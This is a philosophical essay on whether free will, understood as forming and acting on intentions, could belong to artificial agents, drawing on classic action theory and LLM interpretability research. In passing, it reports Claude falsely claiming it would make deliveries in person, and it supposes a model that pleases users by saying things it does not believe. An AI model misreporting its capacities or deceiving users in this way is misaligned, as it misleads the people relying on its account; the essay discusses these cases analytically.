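# Free will as forming and acting on intentions, and whether an artificial agent could have it

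## What it means to locate free will in forming and acting on intentions

Free will is the capacity to choose among several courses of action and to act on the choice. Philosophers have long disagreed about what that capacity consists in. One family of accounts treats it as the ordinary psychological ability to combine beliefs and desires rationally, form intentions from them and act on those intentions. These accounts do not require a soul or a power to override the laws of nature. They differ considerably over how much an agent must be able to do, so a machine may satisfy one account but not another.

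When the chair of a committee calls for those in favour, a member who has decided to vote yes raises her arm. The following night, another member's arm goes up in the same way while he is sleepwalking. An observer who measured only muscles and joints would find no significant difference. Yet she did something and he did not, or at least not in the sense that would let anyone credit or blame him for it. Christian List (2025) points out in *Can AI systems have free will?* that judges make the same distinction when they attribute a premeditated crime to the offender's free will but do not attribute a sleepwalker's accidental harm to his.

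The two movements had different causes. The voter wanted the motion to pass, believed that raising her arm would count as a vote for it, and decided to vote yes. If she had decided to vote no, her arm would have stayed down. The sleepwalker may also have opinions about the motion, but they did not affect his arm, which would have risen whatever he thought.

### The basic terms

The technical use of "intentional" in philosophy can be confusing because it covers any mental state that is about something, such as a belief about the agenda, a desire for coffee, or an intention to vote. An intention is only one kind of intentional state.

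A belief represents how things are and guides action. A desire represents how things are to be, or ranks possible outcomes. An intention is a state of being settled on doing something, and it guides later reasoning and conduct. The committee member might have wanted the motion to pass and also wanted to please a friend who opposed it, but she had an intention only once she had settled on what to do. Practical reasoning moves from beliefs and desires to an intention or an action. It has its own standards, including means-end coherence, which requires people to intend the steps they believe are necessary for doing what they intend. Someone who intends to vote and believes she must be in the room to do it, but has no intention of being there, violates this requirement even if each of her attitudes looks sensible alone.

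These definitions describe what a state does, leaving open whether it is made of neurons or silicon and whether being in it feels like anything. List defines belief and desire the same way, following a long tradition in philosophy and computer science. Anyone who thinks that real belief requires consciousness will find these definitions incomplete. That objection deserves an answer, but including consciousness in the definitions would decide the case against machines before anyone had examined one.

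### Hume's prisoner and Davidson's climber

Much of the dispute about free will concerns determinism, the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes every later state. Compatibilists hold that free will can exist even if determinism is true, and incompatibilists deny this. David Hume gave the classic statement of compatibilism in English in *Of Liberty and Necessity*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He defined liberty as "a power of acting or not acting, according to the determinations of the will", which means that we can stay still or move as we choose. He thought everyone has this power except a prisoner in chains.

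Hume reached the definition by ruling out the idea that free actions are independent of motives. He argued that human conduct is about as regular as anything in nature, and that we rely on this regularity even when our lives are at stake. A man who leaves a purse of gold on the pavement at Charing Cross at noon does not expect to find it there an hour later. A condemned man foresees his death as surely from the steadiness of his guards as from the working of the axe. Our actions plainly depend on our motives, and one that did not would be a matter of chance. It would also be a poor object of praise or blame, because it came from nothing lasting in the person's character. Hume therefore contrasted liberty with constraint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume on Free Will* entry explains the same idea through his earlier phrase "liberty of spontaneity": an agent acts on her own desires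 with no external obstacle in the way, and only someone who confuses causing with compelling will think that this requires an absence of causes.

The account explains why the prisoner is unfree, but it requires too little in one respect. A man who is terrified of lifts would step into one if he chose to, since nothing blocks the door, but his terror prevents him from choosing to. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm raised this objection to every analysis of the form "he would if he chose", because the conditional can be true of a person who is unable to make the choice.

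Donald Davidson, the American philosopher whose work from 1963 onwards shaped the modern theory of action, tried to avoid this problem by putting beliefs and desires where earlier writers had put choosing or willing. Choosing may itself be something a person does, so one can always ask whether she was free to do it, whereas acquiring a belief or desire is normally not something she does. Davidson proposed, roughly, that a person can do something intentionally if she would do it given beliefs and desires that rationalise it. In his usage, beliefs and desires rationalise an action when they show what the agent saw in it, that is, she had some favourable attitude to actions of a certain kind and believed that this was one of them.

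He also held that the belief and the desire must cause the action. Suppose the committee member has two reasons to raise her arm, because she wants the motion to pass and also wants to stretch a stiff shoulder. If she raised it only to stretch, her wish to see the motion pass is not why she did it, and the chair is wrong to count it as a vote. An agent must act because of the reason, not just have it and act, and Davidson took that "because" to be causal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry calls the resulting view the standard theory, on which an intentional action is one that the right mental states cause in the right way.

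It is hard to say what "in the right way" means, and Davidson himself gave the best-known example of the problem. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This want and belief so unnerve him that he loses his grip. They gave him a reason for letting go and caused him to do so, but he did not let go intentionally, and he never chose to. Davidson despaired of saying in general terms how such wayward causation differs from the normal sort, though he still thought that freedom to act is a causal power of the agent.

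Philosophers have since offered repairs, but the example shows that a machine could have a goal, an accurate map, and behaviour that fits both without acting intentionally. For the action to be intentional, these inner states have to produce the behaviour through something like practical reasoning, and anyone inspecting the machine can't tell from its behaviour alone whether they do.

### Plans, desires about desires, and reasons

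Davidson at first held that having an intention is just having a suitable desire and belief. He later considered a person who intends to build a squirrel house but never starts. This person has an intention without any corresponding action, and it is hard to see that intention as just a desire plus a belief. Michael Bratman, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), treated intentions as distinct states with a role that neither beliefs nor desires play. Most philosophers of action now agree with him on this point, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

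Intentions let agents plan, which they need to do because they have little time to think and must coordinate with other people. If the committee member makes up her mind on Monday, she can stop weighing the motion, arrange her Thursday around the meeting and turn down a lunch that would clash with it. A desire to attend would not settle the matter, since she can consistently want both the meeting and the lunch. Bratman later added a further condition for what he called full-blown agency, which is that a self-governing agent has policies about which of her desires to count as reasons. She might, for instance, give no weight to spite when she votes. Such policies keep her conduct coherent over the years, and Bratman argued that this is why they represent her own standpoint and a passing urge does not.

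Harry Frankfurt approached the same question differently in a 1971 article. Many creatures act on their desires, but persons, he thought, also care about which desires move them. He called a desire about a desire a second-order desire. The important kind is what he called a "second-order volition", in which someone wants a particular desire to be the one that leads her to act. He illustrated this with two drug addicts who both crave the drug and also want to stop taking it. The unwilling addict wants to act on the desire to stop, and feels defeated when he takes the drug instead. The other has no preference about which desire he acts on. Frankfurt called this second addict a wanton, and he put animals and very young children in the same class. A wanton may reason very well about how to get what it wants, but it doesn't care which desires move it, so for Frankfurt the question of whether its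 will is free does not arise.

The contrast between the addicts is hard to deny, but neither Hume's definition nor the standard theory captures it, since both men take the drug because they want it and know how to get it. It is less clear whether a hierarchy of desires explains the contrast. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is still only a desire. If a first-order desire can be alien to the person who has it, so can a second-order desire, and adding a third level will not help.

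John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza shifted attention from the agent's attitudes to the process that produces the action. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), they argued that the control required for moral responsibility is responsiveness to reasons. Applied to the committee member, their test considers how the process that actually led to her vote would operate in other circumstances, including some where she had good reasons to vote no. She must recognise reasons in a pattern that an outsider can understand, and some of those reasons must be moral ones. Their requirement for acting on reasons is weaker, since the same process need only lead her to act on a sufficient contrary reason in at least one possible case. They also required the process to be the agent's own, which excludes hypnosis and tampering with the brain.

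This standard explains why compulsion excuses. It also doesn't require open alternatives, a requirement Frankfurt had attacked in 1969 with a much-discussed kind of example. In one such case, a surgeon has planted a device that will force the member to vote yes if she starts to waver, but she never does. She could not have voted otherwise, yet the device did nothing and the vote seems fully her own. Fischer and Ravizza agreed that open alternatives are unnecessary. They focused on how the actual decision came about and how that way of deciding responds to reasons.

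### List's three conditions

List does not accept it. He takes his three conditions, perhaps with some fine-tuning, to be individually necessary and jointly sufficient for free will.

- Intentional agency: the entity can act in a goal-directed way on the basis of intentional states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: there are different courses of action that the entity could take.
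- Causal control: the entity's intentional states are the difference-making causes of what it does.

A difference-making cause is a state whose presence or absence systematically changes whether the action occurs. In List's voting example, the member's intention to vote yes is such a cause if she would not raise her arm without the intention, and would raise it with the intention in other broadly similar circumstances. The exact state of her neurons meets these conditions less well, because she could have had the same intention with slightly different neurons firing and would still have raised her arm. The intention therefore explains the vote better than the exact brain state does, even though the brain state implements the intention.

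List keeps alternative possibilities as a requirement for free will to answer a standard charge against compatibilists, that they save free will by weakening it. He must therefore explain awkward cases such as Martin Luther's. Asked to renounce his criticism of the Church, Luther is supposed to have answered that he could do no other, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett, on whose work List builds, took this as a free act without alternatives. List replies that Luther was able to recant but chose not to because he was unwilling to abandon his values. It is harder to explain how an agent can have alternatives if determinism is true. List's answer depends on describing the agent at the level of its choices rather than its physics.

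Without a further limit, the three conditions would apply to far too many systems. A chess computer evaluates the legal moves and picks the one that scores highest, and a thermostat can be described as "believing" that the room is cold and "wanting" it warmer. List excludes such systems by ascribing free will only where viewing a system as a choosing agent explains its behavior clearly better than not doing so. One can describe the chess program as a function from board positions to board positions with no loss of explanatory power. But without talk of beliefs and choices, we could no longer explain most of what we now can about human beings, from voting to contracts.

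This rule is sensible, but it has a weakness. List allows that an AI system might qualify if its complexity made non-intentional explanation "practically infeasible". But feasibility depends partly on who is doing the explaining. Better tools for analysing neural networks might therefore take away a system's free will without changing anything inside it. List can partly answer this objection because he treats good explanation as evidence of agency, not as what agency consists in. On that reading, better tools would correct our estimate of whether the system is an agent without changing whether it is one.

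His account is also less demanding than those of several predecessors, since it does not require an agent to have desires about its desires, moral understanding or consciousness. Great apes very plausibly have free will on this account, but he does not consider them morally responsible, because responsibility also requires a capacity for moral thought. He adds that agency, choice and control can each be richer or narrower, so free will may come in degrees.

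### One robot under several standards

A university might use a wheeled robot to carry parcels across its campus. The robot has a destination and a map that it updates from its cameras. Its software scores the available routes by time and battery charge, stores the best one, and steers the robot along it until something blocks the way, then computes another.

The robot has liberty by Hume's definition if its stored route counts as a determination of the will. Its wheels turn as the route requires, and it loses its liberty when a student clamps one of them. But the question was whether the robot has a will, and Hume's definition doesn't help us decide that.

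On the standard theory, the robot turns left because its map shows the library on the left and the library is its destination. This explanation has the right form, and the turn is an intentional action if the map counts as a belief and the destination as a desire. But the climber example also applies to the robot. If planning the drop-off draws so much current that the voltage sags and the parcel hatch falls open, by luck at the right door, then the robot's goal and map caused the delivery, but the robot did not make it intentionally.

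On Bratman's account, whether a robot has an intention depends on how it is designed. The stored route settles which way the robot will go and guides its later movements, so it is at least a thin version of an intention. A second robot might store nothing and recalculate its best next movement ten times a second. It would have no plan, even though it could follow the same path across the same lawns and an observer could not tell the two apart. Neither robot has a self-governing policy, because their makers fixed how to weigh time against battery charge and the software cannot question that weighting.

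For the same reason, Frankfurt would class both robots as wantons, if they have desires at all. One could try to fix this by adding a program that monitors the weights and adjusts them toward some preferred setting, which would give the robot a hierarchy of sorts. But it would be hard to believe that this made the robot a person, and that makes Watson's objection look stronger.

The robot fails Fischer and Ravizza's test more plainly. It responds to a closed gate and a low battery, but it treats a pedestrian who has collapsed on the path as an obstacle of a certain width and goes round. Its decision process cannot recognise any moral reason, and Fischer and Ravizza require an agent to recognise some.

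The robot seems to meet two of List's three conditions but may fail the other. It appears to have causal control, because its route changes with its destination, and if the destination stays the same, it still goes to the library whatever the weather. It also seems to have alternatives, because it scores several routes. But a table that takes position, map, destination and battery level and returns the next movement may explain everything the robot does, and more simply than intentions would. If so, the robot fails the first condition, intentional agency, as the chess computer does. I would not insist on this verdict for a more elaborate robot.

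A manufacturer could cite Hume to claim that the robot has free will, and a critic could cite Frankfurt to deny it, even if they agreed about every line of its code. List's conditions are the most useful for judging artificial agents, because he wrote with machines in mind and divides the capacity into parts that one can examine separately. His first condition refers to "intentional states such as beliefs and desires", but an agent could have both without ever being settled on anything, so Bratman's point needs to be added. Frankfurt's demands and those of Fischer and Ravizza concern personhood and responsibility, and a system that didn't meet them might still have the more basic capacity.

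### The complaint that this is only agency

An incompatibilist can accept everything above about the voter and the sleepwalker but reply that it describes only agency, and that freedom requires something more. Thomas Reid argued against Hume in *On the Liberty of Moral Agents* (1788) that the liberty that matters is power over the determinations of one's own will, not merely power to act as the will determines. On his view, if something involuntary settles what I will, being able to do as I will does not make me free. That same year, Immanuel Kant called the compatibilist's freedom a "wretched subterfuge."

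Peter van Inwagen gave the complaint its best-known modern form, the consequence argument. If determinism is true, then what I do today follows from the laws of nature and the state of the world before I was born. Neither the laws nor the distant past is up to me, and what follows from things that are not up to me is not up to me either. The argument applies even when the chain of causes leading to my action passes through my beliefs, desires and intentions.

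Hume anticipated a similar objection, in which an opponent traces every human volition back through a chain of necessary causes to the Creator. The opponent compares the Creator to a man who fires a mine and is answerable for the explosion whether the fuse is long or short. Hume admitted that he could not answer part of this objection. An artificial agent's makers are much closer to its choices in the causal chain than the Creator is to ours, so the worry is sharper in its case and takes the form of an argument from manipulation.

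Defenders of the standard theory concede part of the complaint. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alfred Mele says that the theory explains what it is to act intentionally and was never an account of autonomous or free agency. So even those who accept Davidson's theory should not treat passing his test as sufficient for free will. Compatibilists who go further have two main replies. One is to challenge van Inwagen's inference that because the past and the laws of nature are not up to me, neither is my action. The other, which List prefers, is to ask what purpose the stronger notion serves. A judge who enforces a contract does not ask whether the signatory controlled the formation of her whole character. If the law required such control, nobody would be responsible for anything, and the distinction between the voter and the sleepwalker would be lost.

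The second reply seems to me to show that the compatibilist's notion of free will is worth having, though not that it is all anyone meant by the term. The complaint doesn't by itself distinguish people from machines, because if determinism destroys freedom, it destroys the committee member's as well as the robot's. Only a libertarian, in the philosophical sense of someone who thinks that people have free will and that it requires indeterminism, can use the complaint to distinguish them, and she must then explain what the undetermined element in a human choice contributes.

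In a late 2020 survey reported in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023), 59.2 per cent of respondents accepted or leaned towards compatibilism. Libertarianism drew 18.8 per cent, the view that there is no free will 11.2 per cent, and other answers 11.4 per cent. The survey went to 7,685 philosophers, chiefly in English-speaking departments or publishing in English, and 1,785 completed it, so the figures describe a minority who chose to reply. The compatibilists among them may also hold different versions of the view, since followers of Frankfurt and of List would give the same answer. An account built on intentions therefore starts from a mainstream position, though a survey can't establish that the position is right.

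### The order of the checks

It is best to apply these ideas to an artificial agent in the order in which they depend on one another. The first question is whether there are any beliefs and desires, since without them there is nothing to reason from, and whether they would belong to the program, the device or some larger system. The next question is whether the system forms intentions, since it might hold beliefs and rank outcomes without ever settling on a course of action and keeping to it.

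Domain-generality is the ability to combine beliefs and desires from any subject or setting. The committee member can use anything she knows when deciding how to vote, including a rumour about the treasurer, some half-remembered accountancy or a promise to her sister. The delivery robot can use its map only for deliveries. Without domain-generality, a system may have only part of the capacity to form and act on intentions, however well developed that part is. Questions about alternatives and control come afterwards, because one can ask what else an agent could have done, and whether its intentions made the difference, only once there is an agent with intentions.

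A system might pass all of these checks and still leave the largest doubt about its free will unresolved, because someone designed it and perhaps chose its goals, and it may have no experience of anything. Whether a system like this would have free will is a separate question, and an answer is of little use until the earlier checks are done.

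## Identifying the agent and deciding whether it has beliefs and desires

A woman asks a chatbot when a museum opens, and it answers ten o'clock. If she says that it believes the museum opens at ten, "it" could refer to several things. She might mean the hardware, which is a set of processors in a data centre. She might mean the trained model, the fixed set of numbers that training produced and that serves many people at once. She might mean only her conversation, which began with her question and has no access to anyone else's. And if the company has given the model a memory, a web browser and a booking tool, she might mean all of these together.

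The choice matters because these candidates could believe different things. Suppose she tells the chatbot that the museum now opens at nine. It will then answer her using nine but keep telling everyone else ten. Anyone who treats the trained model as a single believer has to say that it believes both.

List argues that hardware such as a phone does not acquire free will by running an AI app, because free will would belong to the whole choice-making system that the device and its software implement. We already speak this way about people when we say that a person chose and regard her brain as an organ that helps make her choosing possible.

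The remaining candidates for the agent are the trained model, the conversation, and the model with its memory and tools. We could extend List's method and count as part of the agent whatever we have to mention when we explain its behaviour by beliefs and desires. If a booking agent avoids morning flights because of a note it saved last week, the note is part of the agent. If a chatbot saves nothing, the conversation is the natural choice of agent. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), consider a similar proposal, on which a session of chess and a session of poetry with the same LLM are two agents, and only the chess agent wants to win. If each conversation is an agent, deleting a chat gets rid of one. That is odd, but less odd than a single agent with conflicting beliefs about when a museum opens.

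The philosopher Sven Nyholm would draw the boundary wider still, attributing agency to a collaboration between the machine and the people who start and supervise it. This fits the museum chatbot fairly well, since it does nothing until someone types. List replies that a system can be an agent while it is making choices and dormant in between, like a hibernating animal. His reply seems right for a system that works alone for hours after one instruction, but Nyholm's description is better when a person approves every step.

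### Predicting a system by its beliefs and desires

Daniel Dennett proposed a test for beliefs and desires that doesn't require looking inside the system. We take what he called the physical stance when we use mass, friction and the laws of motion to predict how a rock will roll down a slope. Most people take the design stance toward their computers, ignoring the circuits and assuming that the machine will do what its makers built it to do. When we take the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its position in the world, and what it ought to want, and then predict that it will act to get what it wants, given what it believes.

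*Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an online summary of the chapter in which Dennett set out this method, explains how he assigned the beliefs. We assume a system believes the truths that are relevant to its interests and that it has been exposed to. For example, if friends are discussing AI in a pub while a football match plays on the television, those who care only about AI will probably remember the conversation and not the score. We start by assuming the system is perfectly rational, and lower our estimate of its rationality as it makes mistakes.

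Many people would accept this as a useful technique, but Dennett also claimed that having beliefs involves nothing more. On his view, a system believes that it is raining if we can reliably predict it from the intentional stance and the best interpretation of its behaviour includes that belief. He denied that this makes belief a matter of taste. He imagined Martians who could predict human society particle by particle, without thinking of us as wanting anything. Their predictions would all be right, but he argued that they would still miss a real pattern.

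The main advantage of this test is that it holds machines to the standard we use for one another. We can tell that a neighbour wants his ladder back without examining his brain. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) quote the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's related point that if we had written to a pen-pal for a lifetime, we would not need to meet him to infer that he had a mind, and it would be arbitrary to change our view just because he turned out to be a machine. They conclude that we should start by ascribing a mind to anything that seems to have one, and withdraw it if we find a good reason to.

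With LLMs, though, we need to predict what the system will do and give less weight to how it describes itself. Human writing is full of remarks about feelings and plans, so a model that learned from it will produce such remarks whether or not it has feelings or plans. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, gives the example of a vending business that Anthropic let its model Claude run in its offices in 2025. Claude wrote that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It had no body, so no such belief or intention could have been guiding what it did.

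### The thermostat and the chess computer

The trouble with Dennett's test is that very simple things, such as thermostats, pass it. Dennett accepted this and was willing to give an ordinary thermostat about half a dozen beliefs and desires, but he also explained why they amount to so little. Nothing in the device makes its state a belief about temperature in particular, since the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank if it were connected to a float and a valve, or the speed of a train with other connections.

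This substitution becomes harder as we add sensors and more varied behaviour. A household robot with cameras would respond to being in a train, so moving it there would change its inner states. Dennett thought that its states therefore represent its surroundings in a richer sense than the thermostat's do, and that there is "no magic moment" between the thermostat and us at which real belief begins.

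List sets a stricter standard, requiring that talk of choice explain a system clearly better than an explanation without it. A thermostat clearly fails this test, because we can fully explain it as a strip of metal that bends and closes a circuit.

The chess computer is a weaker example than List suggests. He would replace talk of its choices with a rule that leads from one position to the next. Nobody could write out every chess position with its reply, so the practical way to state the rule is to say that the next position is whichever one scores highest on the program's scale of value. This brings back the comparison of options that the rule was meant to remove, as List acknowledges in a footnote. A human opponent will also usually do better by asking what the program is trying to achieve than by thinking about its code. List can still exclude the chess computer, because describing it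 in terms of choice is at best slightly better than using the rule. Shevlin prefers to say that the chess computer has something like beliefs, but that they concern one game and cannot combine with anything outside it, whereas an LLM has belief-like states about almost every subject people write about.

A critic might use List's rule against LLMs. If "it multiplies matrices and predicts the next word" completely explains what a chatbot does, beliefs are as unnecessary here as in the thermostat. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that a non-mental explanation displaces a mental one only if the two compete and the non-mental one is better. Often they do not compete. Neurons explain how my arm goes up, and my wish to vote explains it too. Predicting the next word can itself require reasoning, as when continuing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is". The non-mental explanation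 is also not clearly better. "It multiplies matrices" fits every possible answer equally, so it cannot be used to predict the answer unless someone carries out the multiplications, which amounts to running the model.

### Treating explanation as evidence

For Dennett, any system we can predict "usefully and voluminously" from the intentional stance has beliefs by definition. List treats explanatory success only as evidence of beliefs. He compares it to a driving licence, which is a good sign that someone can drive but is not the ability itself. Similarly, physicists believe in gravity because it explains so much, but they do not think gravity consists in being a good explanation.

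One advantage of List's version is that it can allow a discovery about a system's internal workings to count as evidence that we were wrong to ascribe beliefs to it. Dennett's definition rules this out as long as treating the system as a believer remains the best way to predict it. On List's version, an engineer who read the software of the two campus robots could correct an observer who had ascribed the same states to both.

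But if explanatory success is only evidence, we need some idea of what it is evidence for. List's definitions of belief and desire refer to representations, so it is natural to look for the representations themselves.

### Looking for representations inside the system

Jerry Fodor, Fred Dretske and other philosophers held that a belief must be an internal state that represents something and has the right causes and uses, so predicting a system's behaviour could never be enough to show that it has beliefs. This approach is easier to apply to neural networks than to brains, because researchers can read and change every number in a network while it runs.

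Goldstein and Levinstein list five conditions that theories of this kind impose. A state must carry information about the thing it represents, as smoke carries information about fire. It must help cause what the system does, and the system must use it in something like ordinary reasoning. Some theories also require the relations among a system's states to mirror the relations among the things represented, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Others require that a process like natural selection preserved the state because it did this job. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that LLMs meet all five conditions, but they allow that some of the conditions come in degrees and that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet them slightly.

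Their main example is a 2023 study in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They never gave it the rules or described the board, yet it learned to produce mostly legal moves. They then trained separate programs, called probes, to predict from the model's internal activity whether each of the sixty-four squares held a black disc, a white disc or nothing. The probes were wrong 1.7 per cent of the time.

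This showed that information about the board was present, but the model might not have been using it. The probe might have recovered the list of moves from the model's activity and computed the board from it. So the researchers altered the activity to change the state of a square, and the model's next moves changed to suit the altered board. This worked even for boards that no legal game could reach. The model also did equally well on games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, although the researchers had left all such games out of its training. The model is unlikely to have done this by memorising games.

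List relies on related work by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, first circulated in 2023, on the Llama-2 language models. They recorded a model's activity as it processed the names of places and events, and found that a linear formula could estimate from that activity where the place was or when the event happened. The formula also worked for names it had not been fitted to, and some individual neurons tracked location or date. This is mainly evidence that the model carries the information. Showing that the model uses it also requires changing the model's activity and checking whether its output changes accordingly, as Li and colleagues did.

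Older evidence also supports mirrored structure. In 2022 Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 grids of zeros containing a single 1, with examples that named only northerly or easterly positions. GPT-3 then named southerly and westerly positions correctly, and it also handled rotated grids. What it had learned about "north" from text was correctly connected to "south".

All these experiments used models now several generations old. Later work has moved from studying single representations to studying how models combine them. In 2025 Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced chains of intermediate steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They found that it combined separately stored facts to answer some questions, used the same internal features for a concept in English, French and Chinese, and planned rhymes in advance when writing poetry. In 2026 Adam Karvonen and colleagues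 reported training language models to take another model's internal activity as input and answer ordinary questions about it. Unlike a probe, this method doesn't require researchers to decide beforehand which property to look for.

However, in 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues found that models could do well on standard tests of their grasp of a game or a city's streets even when their underlying maps were partly incoherent. Another group reported the same year that the Othello model relied partly on a collection of narrow rules and partly on its representation of the board. These findings are evidence against the idea that a model consults one accurate map, although people's knowledge of their own cities is also patchy.

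Inferring a missing ability from a single mistake is risky. Grzankowski and colleagues discuss LLMs that could not count the letter r in "strawberry". The models received the word in chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry", so the failure was closer to poor eyesight than to poor reasoning. Grzankowski and colleagues compare other LLM errors to one that people make. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two" without noticing that the Ark was Noah's.

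### From representations to beliefs and desires

A system can represent something without believing it. The Othello model represents the board, but the experiment gives no reason to think that it wants to win or wants anything else. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker explained belief and desire in terms of each other. On his account, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. On this view, a system cannot have beliefs before it has desires.

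It is also an open question whether a model has beliefs. Before we can credit it with believing that the museum opens at nine, it has to treat that sentence as true, and not merely as something people say. Two groups claimed in 2023 to have found internal signals that separate what a model takes to be true from what it takes to be false. Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann argued that the studies were flawed. They still think that LLMs may well have beliefs, because an accurate picture of the world helps predict text about it, and they regard the question as largely empirical.

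The best evidence for desires is behaviour over many steps. Goldstein and Levinstein point to coding agents, which break a goal into parts, write and test programs, and try something else when a test fails. We would naturally say that such an agent believes the fault is in a certain file and wants the tests to pass. But Goldstein and Levinstein note that its goal comes from the user's instructions, that it often begins each session with no memory of the last, and that training, hidden instructions and the user's request may influence its behaviour in conflicting ways. They conclude that LLMs have internal representations, but leave open whether LLMs have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require.

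The first two complications seem weaker than the third. People acquire many desires by being asked to do things, and someone who forgets everything overnight can still want her lunch. Whether a desire given to an agent from outside can count as the agent's own is a separate question. Conflicting behaviour is more serious because if a slight rewording of a request makes the system behave quite differently, it is hard to say what the system was trying to do.

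Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability the most serious threat to the idea that LLMs have beliefs and desires, and suggest two responses. We could treat each session as a separate agent, which removes conflict between sessions but not within them. Or we could suppose that the model has a single underlying aim, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it does not believe. This second explanation is possible, but it needs evidence from the model's internals. Without that evidence, we could dismiss any inconsistency as a lie, and no behaviour would count against the hypothesis.

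Murray Shanahan and colleagues recommended in 2023 that we think of a chatbot as playing a role. We can then talk about the character's beliefs as we talk about Hamlet's, without supposing that anyone has them. Shevlin objects to the stronger claim that there is nothing but role-play. When an actor plays Hamlet, the performance is consistent because a real person has beliefs about Hamlet and intends to portray him. If no actor is playing the chatbot's character, its consistency needs some other explanation. The lack of an actor was plausible for earlier models, which drifted between voices, but it is less plausible for assistants that keep to one manner, take in new information and act on it. If Shevlin is right, the entity to assess is whatever produces the character, and we may learn little about it from the wishes the character professes.

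### The objection that machines have only borrowed meaning

Someone might accept all these experiments and still deny that the machine has any beliefs. John Searle gave the classic argument for this position in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. The man gives sensible answers to written questions without understanding any of them. A computer also manipulates symbols by their form, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. List's view about the bearer of free will suggests the reply that any understanding would belong to the man, the book and the room together. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rule book and still not understand any Chinese.

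The argument relies on a distinction between two kinds of intentionality, or aboutness. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, illustrates it with a person who sees a dog in the yard and a thermometer that reads 22°C. The person's thought has intrinsic intentionality. It is about the dog and means something to her, and if there is no dog, she has made a mistake. The thermometer's reading has only derived intentionality, since it is about the temperature only because people made the device and read it that way. If the figure is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, but it was not mistaken about anything.

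Keshet uses the distinction in an argument with four premises and a conclusion.

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments. We can ask a person who lies on purpose to justify or disown the lie, but we cannot sensibly ask this of someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure.
2. Bearing commitments requires intrinsic intentionality and the ability to regard one's actions as one's own. Someone who intends to keep a promise understands what she has undertaken, and can recognise whether she has done it.
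3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility. It does not depend on indeterminism, but the agent must act for reasons and own what it does.
4. Systems based on the transformer, the network design behind most LLMs, lack both intrinsic intentionality and the ability to regard their actions as their own.
5. Such systems are therefore not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

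Keshet supports the fourth premise mainly by appealing to how these systems work. Training rewards a model for matching the statistics of language, whether or not the result is true. A model that has only processed text has learned how words relate to other words, but has had no contact with the things they refer to. Models that also process images or sound still rely heavily on text, he says, and often describe things that are not there. A model also lacks a single point of view from which it endorses its output. It may produce an argument for keeping promises in one conversation and a defense of breaking them in another, without reconciling the two. Keshet adds that sampling randomly among possible words does not give the model the capacity for choice that it lacks.

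List could accept the conclusion because it is about responsibility. He thinks free will is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, so he could grant the first premise and say that the third describes a more demanding kind of free will than his. He could not accept the fourth as easily, because if no transformer has states that are about anything in their own right, then none has beliefs or desires, and these systems fail his first condition. The claim about owning one's actions is less of a problem here, because a cat may be unable to think of its actions as its own and still want to be fed.

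### The functionalist reply

Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because of its role, which consists of what produces it, how it combines with other states, and what it leads the system to do. On this view, a network's state can be a belief if it has the right role, whatever the network is made of. Keshet answers that matching inputs to outputs as a human does would not make a system's states meaningful to it. That is true, but most functionalists also care about what happens between input and output. This is why the two campus robots can differ while following the same path, and why the Othello researchers had to alter the model's internal activity.

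The thermometer is also a poor comparison because its manufacturer decided that its reading would stand for temperature, whereas nobody decided that a pattern of activity in the Othello model would stand for a black square. The researchers had to search for that pattern. They labelled it, but the model's moves would have followed the pattern whatever the label, or without one, so it is difficult to see how the connection between the pattern and the moves could depend on anyone's interpretation.

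Goldstein and Levinstein compare training to natural selection to explain how a model could be mistaken rather than merely malfunction. Evolution gave toads a visual state that responds to small, dark, moving things because toads with that state caught more flies. Similarly, training preserves network settings that reduce errors, so if tracking the board reduces errors, the resulting state has the function of tracking the board. A state that represents a white square as black is then mistaken, because it fails to perform that function. Training adjusts a network in the direction of improvement, whereas mutation is random, but Goldstein and Levinstein see no reason why this difference should affect whether a state has a function. A critic could object that the function still comes from the people who chose the training goal, but the goal they chose was predicting moves, and the model came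 to represent the board without their help.

Even if a language model never encounters the things words stand for, it is indirectly connected to them. Cats cause people to write about cats, and that writing shapes the model. A barometer can represent a coming storm even though the storm didn't cause the reading, since a fall in air pressure causes both. Some systems also have more direct contact. Google's PaLM-E, from 2023, joined a language model to a robot arm that could pick out a bag of crisps from other objects on a counter. Keshet can fairly say that such contact is still limited, but that makes it a matter of degree, and his fourth premise is about a complete lack of contact.

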